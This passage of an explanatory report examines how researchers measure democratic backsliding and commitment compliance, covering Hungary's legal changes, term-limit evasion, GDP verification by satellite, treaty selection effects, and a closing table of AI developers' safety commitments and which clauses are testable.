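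Much of the difference comes from what each scale covers. V-Dem's liberal index weights checks on the executive heavily, and V-Dem's score for checks by Congress fell from 0.86 to 0.61. Freedom House also cited a weak Congress and a more assertive president, but it spreads its 100 points over many other rights. A one-point drop on each of three indicators would account for the whole decline in its total score.

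V-Dem's experts rate elections only in years when a country holds national ones, so the US election scores for 2025 carry over their favourable view of the 2024 vote. The drop in V-Dem's overall US score therefore doesn't reflect a new judgment about elections. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, told the V-Dem Institute that the November 2026 midterms would be a critical test and that worse election scores would push the country down further.

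In KUOW's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*, White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales rejected the rating, calling V-Dem "blatantly biased" and describing President Trump as a champion of freedom and democracy. V-Dem publishes the individual experts' ratings, which critics can examine to test that charge.

The exact figure warrants caution. Little and Meng had already warned that alarm about American democracy might make experts, many of them based in the United States, more likely to see decline in the countries they rate. They noted that Polity had cut the US score from 10 to 5 between 2016 and 2020, the same score as Somalia and Haiti. However, V-Dem's experts lowered their score for judicial checks on the president only from 0.90 to 0.84, far less than their score for checks by Congress. General hostility to the government would probably have lowered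 both more evenly. Freedom House's separate assessment also supports the direction of the change, though its analysts follow much of the same news.

Public opinion cannot settle the matter either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about seven in ten Americans were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, but people can be dissatisfied for opposite reasons. Little and Meng's election indicators would barely reflect the changes that V-Dem recorded in 2025, because the president's party lost the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and the constitution still limits presidents to two terms.

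### What each kind of measure misses

Counts often lag behind events. If a government closes newspapers the year after an election, the effect may not appear in voting figures until the next election. Many countable indicators are also too easy to satisfy. On one scale that Little and Meng used, a legislature gets the top score if several parties hold seats and the largest has less than 75% of them, so a competitive system can deteriorate considerably before its score falls. The same event can also mean different things. Rafael Correa removed term limits in Ecuador to seek another term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as part of a change that concentrated power in his hands.

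Expert ratings can cover these cases, but outsiders can't see which events led an expert to choose a 2 instead of a 3, and they can't easily tell whether all experts have become stricter together. Experts also depend on information that governments try to suppress, and Gorokhovskaia acknowledges that censorship and the arrest of activists make Freedom House's work harder every year.

Little and Meng suggest asking experts for facts where possible, such as the share of a country's media that the state owns. Other researchers could check that figure more easily than a rating of media freedom, but it would exclude private outlets whose owners take orders from the government.

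## Finding changes that official texts do not show

A government can legally weaken every institution that might stop it. Comparing its conduct with the constitution won't reveal this if the government rewrote the constitution first. Researchers therefore look at who gets appointed, who loses their job and where public money goes, and they check official figures against evidence the government does not control.

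### How a regime changes while obeying its own rules

In an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power all at once. Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, counted five in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. A slower process, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandisement, has become more common. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time. Each change passes by a vote or a lawful decree, so leaders can present it as the will of the voters.

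In a 2010 referendum, Turkish voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Some of the government's reforms also curbed military and civilian elites who had poor democratic credentials themselves, so even critics saw something democratic in those reforms.

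Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) describes leaders who entrench themselves with legal tools that democracies also have. They sue a journalist for libel instead of jailing her, or prosecute an opponent for an ordinary crime. Varol uses "stealth authoritarianism" for practices rather than types of regime, and finds examples in the United States too. A count of jailed journalists would leave out a journalist bankrupted by libel suits. But some libel suits are justified, so a researcher needs to know whether officials sue their critics unusually often and whether they win more often than other plaintiffs.

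In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Kim Lane Scheppele treats a sustained attack on the institutions that check a leader as the main warning sign. Such an attack is hard to recognize because each step may have a respectable explanation. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Viktor Orbán in Hungary added judges to their constitutional courts and gave those courts more cases. A court with more work needs more judges, so critics could not tell whether the leaders were helping the courts or packing them.

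### Why checking each clause is not enough

Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* argues that leaders can assemble an unfair system from rules that exist in respectable democracies. After 2010, Hungary redrew its electoral districts so that their sizes varied by up to 25%, as German law allowed. Unequal districts do little harm in Germany because seats allocated from party lists bring each party's total back into line with its share of the vote. Instead of that correction, Hungary adopted a rule from Italy that gives the winner extra list seats.

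Suppose a country has a million voters, ten districts and ten list seats. The government draws six districts of 84,000 voters and four of 124,000, all within 25% of the average. Its party wins 55% of the vote in each small district and 30% in each large one. The party then has 43% of the national vote but six of the ten districts. German-style lists would reduce it to about 43% of all seats. If the list seats are instead divided in proportion to votes, without regard to district results, it gets four of them and holds half the parliament. A bonus for the winner would give it a majority.

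A reviewer who compared each rule with foreign examples would approve them all. To see the problem, the reviewer has to run votes through the whole system, preferably real votes from an earlier election. Opponents also have difficulty when they judge each change separately. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) concluded from 16 cases that small steps divide and disorient the opposition, partly because no single step seems worth a fight.

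A hostile critic could abuse the argument by picking out the worst rules of almost any democracy and calling the collection a plot. The effects of the rules therefore matter more than their origins.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

In 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote. A single two-thirds vote could amend the constitution, so the government could change any law.

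The official reason for Hungary's new constitution was to complete the break with communism. The existing constitution formally dated from 1949, although parliament had rewritten almost all of it in 1989 and 1990. Parliament adopted the replacement, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011, five weeks after receiving the draft, and only the governing parties voted for it. The government replied to critics that voters had given it a two-thirds mandate and that it had sent citizens a questionnaire. The new constitution's effects are easier to see in appointments than in its text. Scheppele describes how Orbán replaced opposition figures and neutral experts in public bodies with loyalists, and lengthened their terms to outlast a normal government. At the next election, in 2014, Fidesz won about 45% of the list vote and kept two-thirds of the seats.

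Hungarian judges could work until they were 70 until the end of 2011, but from January 2012 they had to retire at 62. *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012) recorded two official aims, a common retirement age across public-service professions and a better balance of ages among judges. The change affected some 200 judges, about a tenth of the total, according to *EU court blasts Hungary over forced retirement of judges* (EUbusiness). Scheppele notes that it opened up nearly half the presidencies of the lower courts, because judges reached leading posts by seniority.

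In November 2012, the EU court ruled against Hungary over a law that lowered judges' retirement age by eight years. According to agediscrimination.info's *Commission v Hungary*, the court accepted that the law could produce a common retirement age, but Hungary had offered no evidence that it needed to make the change so abruptly. The law also would not balance the ages of judges for long, since young lawyers would fill most of the vacancies at once. In *EU court rules Hungary retirement law for judges discriminatory*, the Hungarian Government replied that the law was already gone, because Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck it down in July. The text was gone, but the Constitutional Court had not cancelled the individual dismissals, and a later law gave judges their leadership posts back only if nobody else had filled them.

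**Media regulation.** Hungary's government presented its 2010 media laws as a modern replacement for outdated rules. The laws created a Media Council, and parliament filled all five seats with Fidesz nominees for nine-year terms. When European institutions objected, the government amended some provisions and pointed to similar ones in other countries' laws. In 2021 Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, was forced off the air because the council had refused to renew its licence. The official reason was that the station had broken rules on filing reports. A Budapest court upheld the decision, but the European Commission took Hungary to the EU court, arguing that the penalty was disproportionate and discriminatory.

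**State advertising.** No law told Hungarian ministries and state companies to advertise in friendly newspapers, so the evidence comes from their spending. In February 2015, the media owner Lajos Simicska fell out publicly with Prime Minister Orbán. State advertising in Simicska's newspapers then collapsed, although their readership had not suddenly fallen. In *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), Ádám Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs compared advertising before and after outlets changed owners or allegiance. They found that the state favoured connected outlets with advertising, and that those outlets gave less coverage to government corruption scandals. The government maintained that it bought advertising on commercial grounds. The sudden changes are hard to reconcile with that, because an owner's quarrel with the prime minister rarely changes an outlet's commercial value overnight.

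### After the 2026 election

Scheppele had warned that once such leaders destroyed the checks on their power, voters would be unable to remove them. But in April 2026, Hungarians voted Orbán out, and Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority of its own. The tilted electoral rules had made a change of government harder, but they favored whichever party came first.

The new government soon used the same constitutional power. On 22 June it published a 17th amendment to the Fundamental Law and gave the public five days to comment. Dawn's *Hungary's parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that parliament passed it in July by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz stayed away. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, citing a "serious loss of confidence" in him. It also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court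 judges, which forced out the court's president, Péter Polt. Fidesz counts five constitutional judges who lost their posts early, according to Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026). Members of parliament may now serve for only 12 years, including past service, which particularly affects Fidesz because it had been in power for 16 years.

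Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Hungary*, said the plan to remove President Sulyok by constitutional amendment resembled the 2011 change to judges' retirement. The government could have tried to impeach him, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the process. Magyar answered that voters had given him a mandate to dismantle Orbán's system and that the amendment was a step towards a new constitution. He had unexpected support from András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose own term Fidesz had cut short. Baka considered the move justified if it opened the way to a new constitutional order, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.

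This amendment would also pass a clause-by-clause check. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office*, Sulyok said he signed it because it respected the letter of the law, though he thought it damaged the rule of law. Some of its other provisions spread power more widely. For example, judges can now start the process of removing the heads of the Supreme Court and of the office that runs the courts. The better test is whether the people who fill the vacant posts ever rule against the government that created the vacancies.

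In December 2026, the government published a bill on how to write the new constitution. Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* reports that a 40-member council will advise on it, with ten members from the governing party, six from opposition groups in parliament and the rest from smaller parties, civil society, legal bodies and universities. Magyar expects the process to take at least a year, compared with five weeks for the parliamentary stage in 2011. But the government will write the text. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) cites the political scientist Gábor Török, who thought the bill showed restraint but pointed out that the council will have no power to make decisions. The government says it intends to make a referendum possible, but it has not scheduled one. Observers can check later whether it held a referendum, how many of the council's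 objections it accepted and whether any opposition party supported the result.

### Promises rewritten before they bind

A president who stays in office past a term limit breaks a clear rule, unless he changes the rule first. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) traced how 234 incumbents in 106 countries responded to their term limits from 2000 onwards. According to the researchers' summary in Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term seriously tried to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded. The counts that Little and Meng used give lower rates, 26% and 57%, probably because they include different leaders and attempts.

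None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They used several legal routes:

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Parliament or voters extend or remove the limit | Paul Kagame, Rwanda |
| New constitution | The president argues that earlier terms no longer count | Alberto Fujimori, Peru |
| Court ruling | Judges reinterpret the limit or set it aside | Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua |
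| Placeholder | A successor whom the president can control takes over | Vladimir Putin, Russia |
| Delay | The authorities postpone the election | Joseph Kabila, Democratic Republic of the Congo |

About two-thirds of the attempts to extend a leader's time in office involved an amendment. Roughly 15% went through the courts, according to the researchers' article reprinted in Hot Air's *The new authoritarianism* (2020). Ortega persuaded Nicaragua's judges that term limits violated his human rights. Colombia's Constitutional Court, an important exception, blocked Álvaro Uribe's attempt to extend his time in office again.

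Versteeg and colleagues conclude that courts mostly approved the attempts to get around term limits that they were asked to judge, and that broad resistance movements may protect the limits better. The comparison does not prove that protests made attempts fail, since presidents who face large protests may already be weaker.

Suppose a president limited to two five-year terms removes the limit in year eight and is still in power in year 11. He has broken the rule he took office under but not the current one, so a score based on the current constitution would not count this against him. Other deleted promises create the same problem, so researchers should keep the original wording and record every revision, including for AI developers' safety frameworks. They can also check whether a change benefits the person who made it. A president gains much less by extending the limit only for his successors.

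### Records that reveal practice

The Hungarian evidence came largely from ordinary administrative records. Each kind of record can show something that the text of the law does not, but what it shows may have an innocent explanation that needs to be ruled out.

| Record | What a researcher can check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Whether new post-holders have ties to the ruling party | Every government appoints some allies |
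| Dismissals | Whether critics lose their posts more often than others | Reorganisations and retirements |
| Budgets | Whether funds fall for bodies that opposed the government | Cuts across the whole public sector |
| Case assignment | Whether sensitive cases go to particular courts or judges | Some courts have too much work |
| Procurement | Whether connected firms win contracts without rival bidders | Some goods have only one supplier |

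Changes in how cases are assigned are easy to overlook because the law and the judges can stay the same. In 2012, the head of Hungary's new National Judicial Office could move cases between courts, officially to relieve overloaded ones in Budapest. One of the cases moved was the corruption trial of Miklós Hagyó, a former Socialist deputy mayor of the capital. One transfer proves little, so a researcher would compare the transferred cases with others that had waited just as long, to see whether political cases were moved more often.

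Event datasets let researchers search and count such incidents. The largest effort devoted to backsliding is probably the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset. Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, and the version they used contains 5,979 events from 143 countries between 2000 and 2023. Coders label each event as a precursor of erosion, a symptom, an act of resistance or, in autocracies, a threat to the regime's stability. They also record whether it affects relations between the government and citizens or between branches of government. A purge of judges would be a symptom affecting relations between branches, and a court ruling that stops the purge would be resistance.

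Baron and colleagues used the dataset to examine why two measures of Turkish democracy diverged after 2012. Expert ratings fell sharply, while Little and Meng's index of countable indicators barely changed. The number of recorded events rose in 2013, when police suppressed the Gezi Park protests, and again in 2016, when the government made mass arrests after a failed coup. Neither episode would have affected an index built from election results and formal limits on the executive. The timing supports the expert ratings, although the experts and the dataset's coders may have relied on the same news.

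The total number of events is a poor measure of how bad things are, because the dataset counts a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest as one event each. Its coverage is also uneven, and a repressive country may produce many events every year without getting worse. The dataset is more useful for finding out what happened in a particular country and in what order.

### Two tests for a claim about one case

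Researchers use process tracing to test an explanation of a single case by asking what evidence should exist if the explanation is true. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of its main tests. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. Failing to find it seriously weakens the claim, but finding it proves little. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it weakens the claim only slightly.

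Bayes' rule shows why. The figures below are invented and start from a 50% belief in the claim.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

If Fidesz lowered the judges' retirement age to gain control of the courts, the government or its allies must have had a say in who replaced the retired court presidents. They did, because parliament's two-thirds majority elected the head of the National Judicial Office, who appointed the presidents of the higher courts. The claim that Fidesz wanted control therefore passes this hoop test. It would have been much weaker if the judges had chosen their own leaders.

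The strongest evidence is from 2013, when Fidesz lifted the retirement age for Constitutional Court judges so that five of its preferred judges could stay, according to Human Rights Watch. A government that wanted a common retirement age would have had little reason to do this. The evidence is not conclusive, since constitutional judges serve fixed terms and are separate from the ordinary judiciary, but the official explanation fits both decisions poorly.

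The main weakness of process tracing is that researchers choose the probabilities themselves. Someone already convinced that a government is acting in bad faith may judge every fact unlikely under any other explanation. Researchers can reduce this bias by writing down the tests before examining the records and by asking a sceptic to estimate the same probabilities.

### Checking growth figures against light from space

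Administrative records are less useful when the government can falsify them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot easily falsify. The data cover 184 countries between 1992 and 2013.

Richer places tend to use more light, so reported GDP and light usually grow together. Martínez compared how much reported GDP increased in democracies and autocracies for a given increase in light. Suppose that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but 4% more in autocracies. If the same increase in light reflects the same real growth in both, the autocracies are overstating their growth by a third. Martínez estimated that they overstate it by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy that reports growth of 5.4% has really grown by 4%.

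The main objection is that the relationship between night-time light and GDP may differ between autocracies and democracies. An oil exporter can increase its output without lighting many more streets, and if autocracies depend more on such industries, their GDP will grow faster than their light even if every figure is honest. Martínez found that the difference remained after he controlled for the structure of the economy, urbanisation and the quality of statistical agencies, among other things, though such controls cannot cover everything.

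The pattern of the discrepancies is more persuasive. They appeared after countries became too rich to qualify for cheap loans from a branch of the World Bank, and so no longer benefited from looking poor. They were also concentrated in the parts of GDP that rely on government data outsiders can hardly check. If these economies merely produced less light per dollar, that would not obviously explain either finding.

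The 35% figure is an average, so it cannot show that a particular autocracy lied in a particular year. It also depends on Freedom House's ratings to separate autocracies from democracies, so any errors in those ratings carry over into the estimate.

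## Separating the effect of a commitment from the choice to make it

A government that keeps a commitment might have behaved the same way without it. Comparing what it promised with what it did cannot rule this out, because governments choose which commitments to make. If the governments that sign a treaty already differed from those that do not, those differences, rather than the treaty, may explain their better conduct. Researchers call this a selection effect.

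### What would have happened anyway

Statisticians define the effect of a treaty on a government as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the government's conduct if it signs and Y(0) is its conduct if it does not. Nobody can observe both, because each government either signs or stays out. The invented figures below show both outcomes, measured in violations per year.

| Government | Signs? | Violations if it signs, Y(1) | Violations if it does not, Y(0) | Effect of signing |
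|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | No | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | No | 12 | 12 | 0 |

A researcher would see an average of 3 violations among the signers and 11 among the others. The treaty appears to prevent eight violations a year, but it prevents none. The general rule is:

observed difference = effect on the signers + difference that would have existed anyway

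In the table, the observed difference is −8, the effect is 0 and the difference that would have existed anyway is −8.

Selection can also make a useful commitment look harmful. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) compares treaties to a drug that patients can choose to take. If mostly sick people take it, they may be in worse health than those who refuse it, even if the drug works. Medical researchers avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets the drug. Researchers who study treaties cannot decide at random who signs, so they have to estimate what the signers would have done if they had not signed.

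### Did a promise to the IMF change policy?

The best-documented dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept it must let people buy foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. A government running short of foreign currency may be tempted to ration it instead. New members can put off accepting Article VIII indefinitely, but they cannot withdraw their acceptance.

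Although the IMF itself rarely punished violations, Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting the article put a government's reputation with investors at stake. Using data on 133 countries, she compared signers with non-signers in similar economic circumstances. The estimated probability of restricting payments was 69% for a signer and 87% for a non-signer. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had last imposed restrictions and almost vanished after six years. Simmons also modelled what led governments to sign, but did not correct her estimate of the treaty's effect for that choice.

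Von Stein reanalyzed the same data. Signers had restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signers in 76%, but much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signing. This fits the IMF's usual practice of persuading a country to lift its restrictions before urging it to sign.

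Economic controls cannot capture everything that leads a government to sign. For example, a finance minister who believes in open markets may be more willing to accept Article VIII and less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a government signs, one for whether a signer restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signer does. Each equation's error term represents unmeasured causes. If beliefs like the minister's affect both decisions, the error in the signing equation should be negatively correlated with the errors in the other two. The estimated correlation was −0.53 for signers, which was statistically significant, and −0.34 for non-signers, which was not.

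After this correction, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Von Stein attributed between 31% and 95% of the effect in a standard model to selection, depending on how long ago the country had last restricted payments. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screened governments, since those prepared to do the work of qualifying were already likely to comply.

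Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking the treaty damages a government's reputation, governments that expect to break it should not sign. They added that a government might lift restrictions early because it wants to sign, so some of the improvement before signature would also be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered that possibility and doubted it, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, and a government trying to build a reputation would have little reason to reimpose them so soon.

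Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's signing equation. To keep the years after signature from influencing the equation, von Stein had added a variable that equalled one only in those years. Any country for which the variable equalled one was therefore certain to be a signer, and a model of this type cannot produce reliable estimates when a variable predicts the outcome perfectly.

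They then ran von Stein's model twice, once with the hidden correlations set to zero and once with them included, to separate the effect of her correction for selection from the effect of her other changes to the model.

| Years since last restriction | Effect of signing without the correction | Effect with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 points | 9.8 points |
| 1 | 16.4 points | 12.9 points |
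| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

The correction removed only about four points in the first two rows. Most of the difference between the two studies came from other choices, above all how each model accounted for the time since the last restriction. That weakens von Stein's claim about selection, but it is also a problem for Simmons, because with von Stein's treatment of time, the original model's estimate for countries one year past their last restriction falls from 26 points to about 12.

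Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signer with a similar non-signer. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 countries that signed in the fifth year of a period. They looked for periods without a signature in which a country had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they also compared the countries' openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and level of democracy. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the signers. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and by 24.2 percentage points in the year after.

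These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.7 to 35.6 points, which includes zero, and the interval for the second runs from 3.9 to 43.1. About a third of the signers had no good match, so the results may not apply to them. Simmons and Hopkins concede that matching adjusts only for differences that researchers have measured. A minister's private conversion to free markets could bias the result if it did not show up in trade or capital policy. Article VIII probably did restrain some governments in the first year or two after they lifted restrictions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

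### Why ratifying a human rights treaty can look harmful

Human rights treaties are a harder test of whether commitments change behaviour, because foreign states lose little when a government mistreats its own citizens, whereas investors have a reason to watch how it handles foreign payments. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, studied these treaties in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. She first compared average practice in countries that had and had not ratified each treaty, then controlled for democracy, income, war, population, the previous year's practice and lasting differences between countries. Lower scores are better on every measure in the table.

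| Treaty | Measure | Ratifiers | Non-ratifiers | Ratifiers after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide, 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 | Worse |
| Torture Convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 | No significant difference |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 | No significant difference |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Lack of civil liberty, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 | No significant difference |
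| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men's share of seats in parliament | 91% | 93% | No significant difference |

The ratifiers' advantage disappeared in every row once Hathaway added the controls. Some results, though, depended on controlling for lasting differences between countries. Without that control, the Genocide Convention was no longer significantly associated with worse practice, but the Torture Convention was. Hathaway suggested that ratification might sometimes do harm by relieving pressure for real reform, since governments got credit for joining and few people checked what they did next. She also acknowledged that abusive governments might be more inclined to ratify, or that outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that had ratified.

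Her figures on who ratified the Torture Convention support the idea that joining demanded little of governments. Among countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy, the ratification rate was 49% where torture was rarest and 51% where it was most widespread. The convention's optional Article 21 lets other states file complaints. Its acceptance rate was 42% where torture was rarest and 2% where it was most widespread. Accepting Article 21 was therefore much better evidence of how a government already behaved, which also makes it harder to tell whether the article improved anything.

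### When monitors become stricter

Most research on torture relies on scores that coders derive from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Average scores barely changed over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that practice improved but scores stayed flat because monitors searched harder for abuses, gained access to more places and counted more acts as abuse.

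The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. Coders gave the country the worst score for torture in both years, but they had far more evidence in 2001. Legal standards rose too. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

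Fariss's model resembles the one V-Dem uses for its experts, except that thresholds can change over time. It gives the probability that a source assigns score *k* to a country in year *t*:

P(y = k) = F[α(k, t) − βθ] − F[α(k − 1, t) − βθ]

- θ is the country's true level of respect for rights in that year.
- α(k, t) is the threshold between score *k* and the next one up in year *t*.
- β measures how closely the source follows the true level.
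- F is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose torture scores run from 0 (frequent) to 2 (none), β is 1, and a country's true level stays at 0.5. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the country has an 18% chance of scoring 0 and a 38% chance of scoring 2. If monitors become stricter and the thresholds rise to 0 and 2, the two chances swap. The country's score will tend to fall even though its police have not changed.

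The scores alone cannot show whether monitors became stricter or governments became worse. Fariss therefore added five datasets on mass killings, political executions and similar events, and kept the datasets' thresholds fixed. He considered these datasets a stable baseline because the events are easier to identify than torture and researchers revise the datasets when new evidence appears. Measured against this baseline, average respect for rights declined until the late 1970s and then improved.

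The model with moving thresholds fitted the data better than the one with fixed thresholds. It scored 53,706, compared with 55,027, on a measure that penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of more than 5 or 10 usually counts as substantial. However, the better fit shows only that the annual reports and the event data diverged over time, not that the event data were the stable ones.

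David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged this assumption in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and Fariss's model still produced the same improving trend. When they gave every indicator a similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared. This suggests that the trend came almost entirely from a decline in mass killing, which can happen even while governments continue to torture prisoners.

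Fariss replied that the critics had provided little evidence that monitors' standards had stayed constant. His original results offer some support for his view, because the thresholds for political imprisonment, Amnesty's main concern from the start, showed no upward drift even though the model allowed them to move. The case that monitors became stricter is strong, so flat scores are poor evidence that practice did not change. How much torture declined is much less certain, because the correction depends on data about a different kind of abuse.

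This matters for treaties because many countries ratified them while standards were rising. A government that ratified the Torture Convention in 1988 faced stricter monitors in every later year, and could look worse for that reason alone. Hathaway controlled for a general trend over time, which would remove only some of this bias if standards rose unevenly. Fariss later used his corrected scores in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* and found that ratification was associated with more respect for rights. But correcting the scores does not remove selection, because governments that were already improving may have been more likely to ratify.

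### Who can make a government keep its word

An average across all countries may hide a treaty's effect in some of them. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that treaties work mainly through people inside a country, who use them to set the political agenda, bring court cases and organise protests. People in stable democracies have less need of a treaty, and people in stable dictatorships can seldom use one safely, so Simmons expected the largest effects in countries between these extremes. She found that ratifying the Torture Convention was associated with less torture in those countries.

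To deal with selection, she used factors that influence ratification, such as a country's legal tradition and its procedure for approving treaties. If a difficult procedure delays ratification but has no other connection with torture, researchers can use the delay to estimate the treaty's effect. The second condition is the weak point, because a legal tradition that slows ratification may also affect how courts treat prisoners.

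Chilton and Versteeg made a similar argument about national constitutions. They tested it in a 2016 study of six political rights in 186 countries and developed it in their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They found that governments respected the rights to form trade unions and political parties and to practise a religion more where constitutions protected them. Constitutional promises of free speech and bans on torture made little or no difference on average. Unions, parties and churches have members, money and leaders, so they can sue or campaign when a government violates their rights, whereas a prisoner beaten by the police usually has to act alone.

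Selection could explain part of this too. Countries with powerful unions are more likely to put union rights in their constitutions, and those unions might have protected themselves without the clause. A general wave of reform would explain the pattern less well, because if reforming governments wrote more rights into their constitutions and also behaved better, free speech clauses should look effective too. The contrast between the two groups of rights is therefore stronger evidence than the result for unions alone.

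Even organised groups have limited power. Chilton and Versteeg compare the rights these groups defend to speed bumps, which can slow a repressive government but may not stop a determined one. Their findings also suggest a limit to the constitutional gap scores, which measure whether a government kept its promises but not whether the promises helped.

### Unable or unwilling?

When a government breaks a commitment, the right response depends on why. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually intend to comply with the treaties they sign. They attributed many violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, and the time it takes to change complicated systems. They therefore favoured clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help over sanctions.

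This explanation fits some commitments better than others. Simmons cites research on five environmental agreements in nine countries, which found that knowledge, training and money were crucial to compliance. But in her own results on Article VIII, signers with better bureaucracies were more likely to break the rule, because a government needs competent officials to ration foreign currency. An increase in bureaucratic quality from one standard deviation below the average to one above it raised the probability of restrictions by 38 percentage points, while a similar increase in respect for the rule of law lowered it by 45 points.

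Article VIII commits governments to refrain from certain actions, whereas an environmental agreement may require them to build laboratories and train inspectors. Lack of capacity is a more plausible excuse for failing to build something than for failing to refrain, but it can explain both. A ban on torture only requires officials to stop, but a weak government may be unable to control its police. Researchers can look for a pattern in the violations. If the police mostly torture the government's opponents, weak control is a poor explanation. If a government starts prosecuting abusive officers once it has trained investigators, a lack of capacity was probably part of the problem.

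In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged the optimistic view of compliance, arguing that governments may comply so often because they agree mainly to what they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it required governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Governments can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so these are likely to need stronger enforcement.

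Two invented treaties on pollution show how compliance rates can mislead:

| | Treaty 1 | Treaty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the treaty requires | 5% | 30% |
| Cut governments would have made anyway | 6% | 6% |
| Cut they actually make | 6% | 20% |
| Do they comply? | Yes | No |
| Effect of the treaty | None | 14 percentage points |

Only Treaty 2 reduces pollution, even though every government breaks it and every government keeps Treaty 1. In a real case, the hardest figure to find is how much governments would have cut pollution without the treaty. Budgets, forecasts and internal plans from before the negotiations are useful because they record what a government already expected to do.

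## What AI developers have promised and what records exist

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have made public promises about safety, some to governments and some in their own policies. Most are voluntary, so the selection problem in research on treaties applies to them too. Some clauses are as easy to check as a pledge to cut a tax rate, while others are so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them.

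| Commitment | A clause outsiders can test | A clause they cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Publish a report on each significant new public model | Give priority to research on AI's risks to society |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025 | Hold back a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's own thresholds |
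| A company's own framework: Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Publish a report on risks every three to six months | Make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguards |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Put non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository | Strengthen internal oversight |

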